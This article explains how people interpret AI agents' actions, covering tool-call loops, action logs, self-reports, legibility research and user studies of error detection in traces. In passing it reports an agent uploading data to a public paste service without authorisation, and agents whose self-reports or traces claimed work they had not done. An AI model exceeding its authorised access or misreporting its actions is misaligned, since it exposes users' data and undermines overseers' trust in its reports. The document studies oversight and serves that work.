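# Can People Understand an AI Agent's Actions? Tool Use, Pauses, Refusals and Action Traces

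## What is there to understand in an agent's actions?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task through a series of actions in software or in the physical world. A chatbot answers a request with text, but an agent can also open files, run programs, search the web, fill in forms and send messages on the user's behalf. Agents now write software, edit spreadsheets, operate web browsers and sort email. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that some run for hours or even days. An observer is anyone who tries to understand what an agent is doing or has done, such as the user who gave it the task, a supervisor, a bystander, or someone investigating after something has gone wrong.

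Software developers probably have the most practice at understanding an agent's actions, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions sampled in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Even developers are often unsure. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit an agent, 73.9% of survey respondents review the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% check its reasoning or logs, yet 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me".

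### The cycle of model and tools

A language model by itself produces only text. It becomes an agent when other software finds in that text a request to use a program, and runs the program. Such a request is a tool call. It may ask for the contents of a file, the result of a command or a click on a button. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

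1. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model.
2. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call.
3. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Control then passes back to the user.

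That last message can come after hundreds of tool calls. It may answer the request or ask the user a question, so the end of a cycle is not always the end of the task.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the software underlying the coding agent Claude Code, gives a short example session. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Then it writes: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." A programmer could recognise the repair from the order of the calls (test, read, edit, test), even with all of the agent's text removed. An agent that edited the file but never reran the tests could have written the same closing sentence.

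Developers can have the software run some tools automatically, block others, or hold a call until the user approves it. After a denial, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A change of approach that seems odd may therefore have an ordinary cause, such as a permission the user refused two steps earlier.

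### Log, trace and self-report

An agent's run leaves several records, and the agent writes only some of them. The surrounding software writes the action log, which lists the tool calls and their results. Because the agent doesn't write the log, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses it to check two records the agent does write: the plan it states beforehand and the self-report, its closing message about what it did.

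The trace is whatever an interface shows the observer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, list its usual contents as an overview of planned steps, descriptions of the actions and the reasons for them, summaries, citations and screenshots. In Magentic-UI, the browser-operating agent they studied, a user sees a line of text for each action and can collapse a group of actions into a summary or jump from an action to the matching screenshot. Some of this comes from the log and some is the agent's own prose. Researchers also use the term "trajectory", usually for the tool calls and the agent's text together.

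The log is the most reliable of these records, but it has gaps. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring agents at the operating-system level, points out that an agent's recorded trajectory does not show what the programs it executed actually do. If an agent runs a script, the log holds the command and the script's printed output, but it may not show which files the script opened or which servers it contacted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public artifacts on agents, found that 40 clearly described tool use and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But knowing that an agent made a call does not show who authorised it or whether anyone checked the result.

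### Calls, pauses, stops and omissions

Tool calls are the most common kind of action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, which they sort into reading, writing, executing, network access, orchestration (managing task lists and helper agents) and a remainder. Only 1,148 of the calls, about one in 310, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletion, so an observer looking for dangerous calls has to check a great deal of harmless reading and editing. The field has no agreed vocabulary for finer distinctions, though Gao and colleagues propose one with 10 kinds of action, 46 subtypes and 120 categories beneath those.

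A pause is a period when the observer sees no new action. The model may still be producing text, a program may be slow, or the software may be waiting for the user's approval. People act on how they interpret these delays. In a sample of 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, Anthropic attributed 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or excessive.

Agents also stop on their own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns from the same study, the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included missing credentials or access (12%) and needing approval (11%). Claude itself assigned these reasons, so the percentages depend on how well it classifies its own stops.

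The software that calls the model often receives more information about why it stopped than the user does. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate labels for a response that ended normally, a tool call, a length limit, a pause after too many rounds of web search or similar tools, and a refusal. A failed request returns an error instead. The model can also end its turn normally with an empty response. Unless the interface passes this information on, any of these may look to the user as if the agent has stopped responding.

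Omissions are harder still to understand, because they leave no entry in a log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that reviewers need help with information that the agent looked for and did not find, sources that it never opened, and choices too small to justify an interruption. In one of their tasks, an agent had to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site. In most failed runs, it did not scroll down to the appetizer section, although the heading was visible. Agents sometimes mention omissions themselves. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from self-reports, 1,075 were statements like "I did not modify the config". They count such a claim as supported when no log entry touches the file. That test only works for omissions that somebody has named, and even then a script could have changed the file without the file's name appearing in the log. To notice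 other omissions, the observer needs an independent idea of what the agent should have done.

### Why the agent's words still matter

Most traces show these actions alongside text, and a single message from the model can hold both text and tool calls. The proportions vary a good deal. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents wrote roughly one response for every eight or nine tool calls, and only 11.5% of sessions contained any recorded thinking, with a median length of 40 characters. Gao and colleagues used a model to label the behaviour in traces from two agents that repair software. Reasoning made up 24.0% of the labels for HyperAgent and 15.7% for SWE-Agent, while executing made up 17.3% and 29.5%, though the two agents worked on different samples of problems. A person who can follow one agent's trace may find much less explanation in another's.

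An agent's words can clarify what its actions leave open, as when it writes that it needs approval, but they can also mislead. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) named "legibility of agent activity" as a practice for keeping agents safe and accountable. (Legibility can also mean, more narrowly, how quickly and correctly an observer can infer an agent's purpose from its actions.) The paper recommended giving users a ledger of the agent's actions and reasoning. It also warned that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write out, and that an agent asked to justify itself afterwards is likely to produce "confabulated reasoning".

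### The duplicate subscription

Suppose a user finds two charges for the same streaming service and asks an agent to cancel the duplicate. The agent opens the billing page, waits 40 seconds and stops without sending a final message. At least three causes could explain this record.

The agent may need permission. Cancelling changes the account, so the software may be holding the call until the user approves it, perhaps with a prompt in a window the user has not noticed. The user should check which of the two subscriptions the agent has selected and approve the call if the selection is right, rather than send the request again, which would achieve nothing.

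Or the page may have failed, in which case there is nothing to approve. The user should check the account before retrying or cancelling by hand, because if a cancellation did go through before the failure, a second attempt could end the subscription the user wants to keep.

The agent may instead have judged the request risky, perhaps because the second subscription is in another person's name or the page mentions a charge for early cancellation. The user should then find out what the objection is before doing anything else. Retrying immediately is sensible after a page failure, but here it would ignore a warning that might be correct. If the second account belongs to a daughter who still uses it, the agent was right to stop. If the user knows that both accounts are their own, they can tell the agent so and let it continue.

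The surrounding software could often tell these causes apart, since a held call and a failed page load leave different log entries. Refusals may be harder to identify. Anthropic has a refusal label that safety classifiers return, but a model that ends its turn because it has doubts would probably get the same label as one that has finished its work.

### Four judgements, and how to measure them

The user in this example has to work out what the agent did, why it did it, whether it was correct, and what comes next. Getting one of these right does not guarantee getting another right. *AgentSpy* recounts one of the cases that OpenAI began to disclose in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public paste service without authorisation. The agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but uploaded it to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. An observer with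 the log would know what the agent did but might well be wrong about why, since the upload looks like a deliberate leak. Someone who understood the purpose would still have to recognise that the upload was unacceptable.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that spreadsheet agents succeed only 44–70% of the time on real-world benchmarks and give users few ways to understand what the agents decided, why, or whether the result is correct.

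Researchers can test each judgement against a right answer.

| What the observer judges | In the subscription example | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Did it cancel anything? | Ask for the actions and compare the answer with the log |
| For what purpose | Why did it stop? | Ask the observer to name the goal |
| Whether it was correct | Was it right to stop there? | Plant an error and see whether the observer finds it |
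| What comes next | Will it go on after approval? | Cut the trace short and ask for the next step |

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies on AI explanations, found that researchers often measure understanding by asking participants to rate it themselves in a questionnaire, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Some studies also used objective measures, and one used five kinds of quiz question alongside participants' own ratings.

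Ratings of confidence, trust and preference help a designer judge whether people will accept an interface. They measure apparent understanding, which is a person's feeling that they understand the agent, even if they are entirely wrong about it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn about such measures in the title of their paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new way of presenting traces and recorded confidence separately from accuracy and the time people took to find errors. Confidence rose without a meaningful gain in accuracy.

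## How do people infer a purpose from actions?

People usually work out what someone is trying to do by asking which goal would make their actions sensible. Someone who fills a kettle and takes a cup from a shelf is probably making a hot drink, because those steps would be an inefficient way to pursue almost any other goal. Cognitive scientists call the formal version of this reasoning inverse planning. It finds the goal that best explains a person's actions, whereas planning finds actions that will reach a goal.

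Researchers have tested this account with animated figures, and roboticists have used it to design movements that people can understand sooner. The account is also a natural starting point for thinking about software agents, although they fit several of its assumptions poorly.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that observers have an intuitive theory of how others behave. According to this theory, an actor has a goal and chooses actions that are a roughly rational way of reaching it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, lets the observer apply the theory in reverse:

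P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the observer's belief in a goal after seeing the actions. It is proportional to the probability that someone with that goal would act this way, multiplied by the prior, which is the probability the observer gave the goal beforehand. The observer calculates this product for every goal under consideration, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

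To use the formula, the observer needs some idea of how a person with a given goal would act. Models of this kind usually make an action less probable the more it costs in time, distance or effort:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The number β sets how rational the actor is. If β is very large, the actor nearly always takes the most efficient route. If β is zero, the actor behaves at random, and the observer can't infer a goal from their actions. At values in between, the observer will overlook a small detour but treat a large one as evidence that the actor is heading somewhere else.

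The idea that people expect others to seek rewards and avoid costs predates this model. Liu and Spelke (2016) call it a long-standing principle in theories of how people understand one another, and note that children attribute beliefs and desires to others by the age of five. The principle allows for mistaken beliefs, so walking to a closed shop is reasonable if you think it is open.

The model fits human judgements fairly well in simple settings. *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) reports that it matched numerical predictions adults made in an experiment and broadly accounted for several inferences that infants make before they can speak. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) describes two further experiments on how people judge a goal during an action and in retrospect. The 2009 experiments used animated figures moving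 through simple mazes. Mazes suit the model unusually well because the observer can see every possible destination and easily tell which route is shortest.

People also see purposes where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, and nearly all of them described it as a story about characters with motives. Inverse planning suggests one reason. Bayes' rule compares only the explanations the observer considers, so if "no purpose" is not among them, the most probable explanation will always be some purpose.

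### Is the agent backing up the files or deleting them?

Suppose an observer watches an agent work in a folder of old files. The observer thinks the agent is either backing up the files or preparing to delete them, and considers both equally likely. The agent lists the folder's contents and then creates a second folder called "archive".

| Step | Probability if backing up | Probability if deleting | Belief in "back up" afterwards |
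|---|---|---|---|
| Before any action | | | 0.50 |
| List the folder | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Create an archive folder | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Listing the folder is likely, but equally likely for either purpose, so it doesn't help the observer tell them apart. Creating an archive folder is less likely, even for an agent making a backup, but it changes the observer's belief a good deal because it is six times as likely under "back up" as under "delete". With equal priors, the probability of "back up" becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 0.86.

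Agents list and read files for almost every purpose, so an observer could follow a long stretch of a log without learning much about the agent's goal.

The prior also matters. An observer who knew that the user had asked the agent to free up disk space might initially give "back up" a probability of only 0.2. The same two steps would then raise it to 0.6. Two people can read the same trace, reason about it correctly and still disagree, because only one of them knew what the user asked for.

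### Legibility and predictability

If observers reason this way, a designer can choose actions that lead them to the right answer. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) develops this idea for robot arms and distinguishes two easily confused properties. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

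*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to express the difference between predictable and legible movement. The most predictable movement maximises P(movement | goal), and the most legible one maximises P(goal | movement).

To calculate the second quantity, a planner needs to estimate what an observer will believe partway through a movement. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, do this by measuring detours. For each possible goal, they add the cost of the movement so far to the cost of the cheapest way to finish, then subtract the cost of the cheapest route from the start. The result is how far out of its way the robot has gone if that is its goal, and the belief in each goal is proportional to:

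exp(−detour) × P(goal)

For example, a robot might be reaching for one of two cups that an observer initially considers equally likely. Its movement so far lies on the best route to the right-hand cup, so the detour for that cup is 0 and its weight is exp(0), or 1. The same movement would be a detour of 2 units on the way to the left-hand cup, so that cup's weight is exp(−2), or about 0.14. The observer then assigns the right-hand cup a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.14), or about 0.88.

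The legibility of the whole movement is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal at each moment. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, write it as an integral over time. For separate steps, such as tool calls, a sum does the same job:

legibility = Σ w(t) × P(true goal | actions up to t) / Σ w(t)

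The weights w(t) are usually larger near the beginning, since early information is more useful and the goal of almost any movement is clear by the end.

In the folder example, suppose the agent really is making a backup. The observer's belief in "back up" is 0.5 after the first step and 0.86 after the second, so with equal weights the legibility score is 0.68. If the first step counts double, the score falls to 0.62. Now suppose the agent creates the archive folder before listing the files, and the probabilities stay the same. The belief is then 0.86 after each step, so the score is also 0.86. The observer ends up just as sure as in the original order, but gets there one step sooner.

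A user who already knew about the backup might find this second order slightly odd, since people usually look at what is in a folder before creating a place to copy it. The more legible order would then be less predictable.

The same conflict arises when a robot reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. People expect a straight reach because it is efficient, but for much of the way the robot could be heading for either object. The robot can make its reach more legible by swinging its arm out to one side, away from the object it is not reaching for. This takes longer, and an observer who already knew the goal might wonder why the arm was not moving directly towards it.

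Movement can be both legible and efficient. Goyal and colleagues point out that the most predictable movement is also the most legible when an efficient route to the true goal would make no sense for any other goal. For example, a robot in a corridor cannot travel efficiently towards both ends. In some mazes, several routes to the goal are equally short, but one leads away from the other possible goals sooner, so a robot can take that route without losing time.

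Shi and colleagues built a system that lets its user set how legible a robot's movement should be, from very clear to deliberately ambiguous, so the same mathematics can also be used to hide a goal. They tested it in simulation, without human observers.

### Does legible movement help people?

The original studies tested these ideas with online videos. Participants watched the first part of a robot's reach, said which object they thought it was going for and rated their confidence. A movement counted as more legible if it led to earlier and more confident correct answers. This tests goal inference directly, but participants had no task beyond watching and answering.

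Dragan and colleagues then tested the movements by having eighteen participants prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups and the participant gathered the ingredients that matched the cup's colour, so it was useful to know early which cup the robot was reaching for.

Each participant did the task three times, once each with predictable, legible and functional robot movements. Functional movements only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and they tended to wander. The researchers generated a small set of them and used the least legible, so this condition was close to a worst case.

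When the two possible cups stood close together and further from the robot, participants identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took much longer with functional movement than with either of the other two. When the cups were far apart, legible and predictable movement worked equally well.

The time saved did not lead to a statistically significant reduction in average total task time, although 15 participants finished the task faster with legible movement. Video recordings showed that some people recognised the cup early but then hesitated, looking back at the robot to make sure.

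One participant noticed that the robot fetched the cups in the same order every time. He then identified the cup almost immediately, even with the wandering movement, because he no longer relied on the movement.

Participants tended to rate the legible movement as more predictable than the efficient one. The researchers had expected the opposite. The participants' ratings of legibility and predictability were closely correlated (0.91). Some described the legible movement as "direct" or "efficient", although it was the longer of the two, and some mistakenly said that the efficient movement had started towards the wrong cup.

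In a follow-up study, 16 people who did not have to coordinate with the robot imagined how it would move and then watched both versions. About 70% of the time, they chose the efficient movement as closer to what they had imagined. When a movement is easy to work with, people seem to come to believe that they expected it. Asking users afterwards whether an agent behaved as they expected may therefore be a poor way to measure predictability.

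Some participants also saw intentions in the wandering movement, much as Heider and Simmel's viewers found a story in moving shapes. They said that the robot was searching, had its own agenda or had "tricked" them. A couple of them rated this version the most intelligent of the three. The path actually came from a planner that samples positions at random until it finds a way through.

#### A series of choices

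An agent that calls tools makes a series of separate choices, and often cannot be sure what each will lead to. The closest equivalent in this research is Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I’m doing*, who extended legibility to Markov decision problems, a standard model of choosing one action after another when the results are uncertain. Their method, PoL-MDP, scores each action by how valuable it is for the true goal compared with the other possible goals:

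legibility of action a in state x = exp(β × Q(x, a) for the true goal) / Σ exp(β × Q(x, a) for each goal)

Q(x, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state x and then acts as well as possible. An action that is equally valuable for every goal gets a low score, no matter how useful it is.

PoL-MDP treats each step without regard to earlier ones, though human observers presumably take them into account. This simplification makes it fast. It always found a solution, while an earlier method that tracks the observer's belief over the whole history failed to find one within two hours in roughly 40–60% of cases in most of the tests.

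To test whether this helped people, Faria and colleagues recruited 150 participants online. Each watched ten short videos of a robot moving through a maze with six coloured areas, and stopped each video when they thought they knew which area the robot was heading for. One group saw a robot that used PoL-MDP, and the other saw a robot that simply took an efficient route.

Participants identified the goal correctly in 85% of predictions with the legible robot and 70% with the efficient one. Average times were 15.67 and 18.22 seconds, respectively, but the researchers recorded a wrong answer as taking the full length of the video, so part of this difference comes from accuracy rather than speed.

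Efficient movement was still quite informative, since guessing among six areas would be right only about 17% of the time. The people who watched the efficient robot were wrong 30% of the time, yet they were nearly as confident as those who watched the legible one, averaging 5.78 out of 7 compared with 6.08.

#### Which goal does the observer need to know?

All of these experiments define the goal as the place or object the robot is trying to reach. Goyal and colleagues asked whether this goal is what people need to know when they are moving too. Forty-five participants walked up and down a two-metre-wide corridor, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot approached them head-on.

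The robot used five strategies. One made its destination as clear as possible, and another only avoided collisions. The other three signalled which side the robot would pass on. One of these kept to a randomly chosen side throughout the encounter, and the other two adapted to the person's movement.

Making the robot's destination clear did not help. Participants rated that strategy's competence at 4.62 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.05 for plain collision avoidance, which was not significantly different, and 5.66 and 5.75 for the two adaptive strategies. In a corridor, people could already see roughly where the robot was going, but they needed to know whether it would pass on their left or right.

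The researchers also calculated how early the person and the robot settled on paths that would keep them comfortably apart. On average, this happened 0.08 seconds before the closest point of the encounter when the robot signalled its destination, 0.28 seconds before when it only avoided collisions, and between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds before when it signalled a side.

This analysis was exploratory, added after the main one, and it does not isolate the effect of signalling. The robots that signalled a side also did more to avoid a collision, so people may have preferred them partly because they got out of the way. The robot that chose its side at random provides better evidence, because people still settled on a path sooner even though it went against the usual passing convention about half the time.

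A second group of 45 people did the same task with three of the strategies while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked more slowly than the first group and reported about twice as much mental demand. Their ratings did not differ significantly between strategies, but they settled on a path earlier with the two adaptive strategies (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest point) than with plain collision avoidance (0.81 seconds).

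The researchers expected legible movement to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did. Legible movement apparently still helped, though people's ratings barely reflected this, so ratings can understate people's understanding as well as overstate it.

#### From recognising a goal to acting on it

An observer who has worked out what a robot is about to do must still decide whether to intervene. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this decision in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. They asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and to push the arm towards the right place whenever they thought it necessary. Each person watched 64 attempts. Without correction, the robot would succeed in 75% of attempts for some participants and 25% for others.

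The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss some of its mistakes. Instead, people tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and were more likely to correct the competent robot unnecessarily. The incompetent robot may have needed so many corrections that people gave up on some. Either way, how people respond to an action does not reliably show what they think its purpose is.

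### Do the assumptions hold for software agents?

All of these experiments used robots or animated figures. Applying the results to software agents requires assuming that the observer knows the possible goals, that the agent acts in ways the observer considers efficient, and that the observer can see the actions. Each assumption is easier to satisfy with a robot arm and four cups than with a software agent.

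#### A known set of goals

The restaurant, maze and corridor studies gave observers between two and six possible goals, but a software agent might create a folder for more reasons than anyone can list. Suppose the agent in the earlier example might also be collecting the files to send them somewhere else. If this third purpose has the same prior probability as the other two and makes each step as likely as "back up" does, the probability of "back up" after both steps should be 0.46. An observer who hasn't thought of the third purpose will still put it at 0.86.

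The observer's beliefs always add up to 1, so they don't show that a goal is missing. Suppose the agent next opens the user's address book, which has a probability of 0.01 under both "back up" and "delete". Belief in "back up" stays at 0.86 because the step is equally unlikely under both. A sensible observer would notice that neither purpose explains the step and look for another one, but comparing the two goals leaves out this useful evidence.

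A goal can also be a step toward a larger goal. An agent may create an archive folder to back up some files, back them up so that it can delete the originals, and delete the originals to free up space. An observer who correctly infers one of these goals can still be wrong about the next.

Users have an advantage over the participants in these studies because they normally gave the agent its task. They often know the overall goal and need to find out how the agent has interpreted it, or what it is about to do next. Their situation is closer to the corridor than to the tea orders. Someone editing a spreadsheet alongside an agent may care less about the report it will eventually produce than about whether it will overwrite the column they are working on.

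#### A shared idea of efficiency

Even with robots, people's judgments of efficiency do not always match what the formulas calculate. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni showed 300 people videos of a robot waiter approaching one of two tables in a simulated restaurant. The planner estimated the robot's goal from the length of its route.

When the researchers asked how people had decided which table the robot was approaching, 158 comments mentioned its direction of movement, 92 mentioned its eyes or where it was looking, and 63 mentioned its distance from the tables. Sudden turns seemed to confuse people, even when the robot was closer to their table throughout. The researchers suggest that a model based on the robot's heading might predict people's judgements better.

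The differences are likely to be greater with software agents, because the same action can take an agent and a person very different amounts of time and effort. A person would not open 400 files to find one date, but an agent may do so in a few minutes. An agent may also write a program to do something that a person would do with two clicks, or take a strange route because the obvious tool is unavailable. The unauthorised upload described in *AgentSpy* was a short route to the agent's goal, given the tools it had, although it looked like a leak.

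An observer who reasons correctly can still infer the wrong purpose if they have the wrong idea of what is normal. Suppose the agent in the folder example starts by deleting temporary files because the disk is nearly full and it needs space for the backup. The observer doesn't know this, and gives the step a probability of 0.02 if the agent is making a backup and 0.4 if it is clearing out files. Their belief in "back up" drops from 0.5 to 0.05. If agents with a nearly full disk actually take this step in 30% of backups, the belief should have dropped only to 0.43.

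Some agents act in familiar ways. Programmers can follow a coding agent's repairs because they make repairs in much the same way themselves. People may also get used to an agent's habits. Dragan and colleagues left open whether legible movements become predictable once people have seen enough of them.

Inverse planning can lead an observer to see a purpose in an agent's mistake. When the agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study failed to scroll down to the appetizer section of a recipe site, an observer who assumed it was acting sensibly might have concluded that it already had everything it needed. Lowering β in the model allows for some irrationality, but it treats errors as random, so it doesn't help much when an agent makes the same mistake every time. A further difficulty is that researchers dispute whether language models' behaviour reflects motives at all.

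#### Actions that the observer can see

Early work on legibility assumed that observers could see the whole movement. Taylor and colleagues tested what happens when they cannot. They placed five imaginary customers around one table, each facing a different way, and designed routes that were both informative and visible to a particular customer. As the robot travelled to that table, the customer with the worst view could see it for 25% of the standard route and 43% of the route designed for that customer.

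The new routes helped customers with a limited view identify the robot's goal for longer before it arrived. They did not help customers who could already see most of the room, and a route designed for one customer was often less clear to the others at the table. The new routes sometimes caused more moments of confusion, even for the customer they were meant to help.

The interface largely determines what an observer can see of a software agent's actions. A summary such as "organised files" could cover both listing a folder and creating an archive, hiding the one step that distinguishes a backup from a deletion. Scripts and refused permissions can leave similar gaps.

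Inferring a purpose also depends on attention. In Goyal and colleagues' model, the less attention an observer pays, the more evenly their belief is spread over the possible goals, until they learn nothing from the robot's movement. Their distracted participants still responded to the robot, but they were sharing a narrow corridor with it and had to get past it. A software agent can complete an entire task in a background window without the user needing to look.

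## Can people tell from a trace what an agent did and whether it went wrong?

People can read an agent's trace after a run to find out what it did or to judge whether the result is right. Finding out what it did seems easier. In the few experiments so far, people with a well-organised display correctly answered about 85–93% of factual questions about a run. When the agent's result was wrong, they handled it correctly in only about 40–70% of cases.

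Most of the evidence on wrong results comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who ran three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 participants each. All participants worked for a large technology firm and were somewhat familiar with agents.

### The aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. They could read the full trace, edit its plan, take over the browser and try again. They gave the agent three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, collect the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they visited four times a year.

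To answer the question, the agent needed the price of the passes and the daily price for each family member. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common error, which affected six participants, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six noticed, but still did not get the right answer.

The agent made other assumptions that were just as easy to miss. It assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents have their own ticket prices. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this. One wanted the agent to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices.

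The ten wrong answers depended on both the person and the agent, so they don't all show that somebody misread the trace. The three people who overlooked the estimate are more direct evidence of misreading. A plausible price does not look like a mistake, and many participants focused on the final answer or looked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

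Reading the trace did not always help, because the trace could be wrong. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

People watching an agent live can miss some of its actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, participants saw the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

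### Flowchart, citations or checklist?

Participants in the first study found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays for the second. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another, the citation display, was a short written explanation of the answer with links to screenshots.

The specification display was a checklist of requirements a correct answer had to meet, followed by the agent's assumptions. For example, if the task was to find the price of a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the search covered Fridays.

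Participants judged whether the answer to each finished task was correct. They could also say they did not have enough information, which the researchers accepted as the right response for some tasks. The original trace was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
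| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

This comparison between displays is weak because each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The specification display may look best only because its tasks were easier. The percentages for wrong answers are also based on small numbers, with 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23.

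With all three displays, participants were much better at accepting right answers than at catching wrong ones. Someone who tends to accept whatever the agent produces would show the same pattern.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps made sense. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar.

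Sensible steps are good evidence of what an agent is trying to do but much weaker evidence that it succeeded, because an agent can make a mistake in carrying out a good plan. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It applied the student filter and sorted the results by price, as a person might, but it searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A flowchart with the boxes "search", "filter" and "sort" would look the same for either city.

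Reasonable-looking steps may be only weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. Suppose a reader initially thinks the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the steps look reasonable in 95% of successful runs and 80% of failed ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing reasonable steps should raise the reader's belief that the answer is right from 0.50 to only 0.54. A reader who wrongly assumes that only 20% of failed runs look reasonable would raise it to 0.83.

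Seeing an agent's process helps people find mistakes in its plan. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, as the task required. Others became suspicious when the agent did the task differently than they would have. That suspicion is less useful when an agent has a good reason to work differently from a person.

Supporting evidence could also give people false confidence. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Some participants did not open all the screenshots that supported a claim, and several missed something but believed they had checked thoroughly.

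The specification display drew attention to the requirements the answer had to meet and away from the process. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, but others had trouble relating the checklist to what the agent had done. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with this display, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. This may help explain why the specification display took longer.

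### Testing a combined display

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Symbols showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted.

Twelve new participants used this display and a copy of the original one. They judged two right answers and two wrong ones with each display, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and the tasks paired with each. Participants could use a web browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

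| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. This makes it possible to compare effects on seconds, percentages and ratings. For the time taken to catch an error, the standard deviation across the two displays was about 61.7 seconds:

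(229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.67

Small samples tend to exaggerate this figure slightly, so Hedges' g corrects it. Here, the correction multiplies it by about 0.97, which gives −0.65. The minus sign means participants took less time with the new display. The researchers treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

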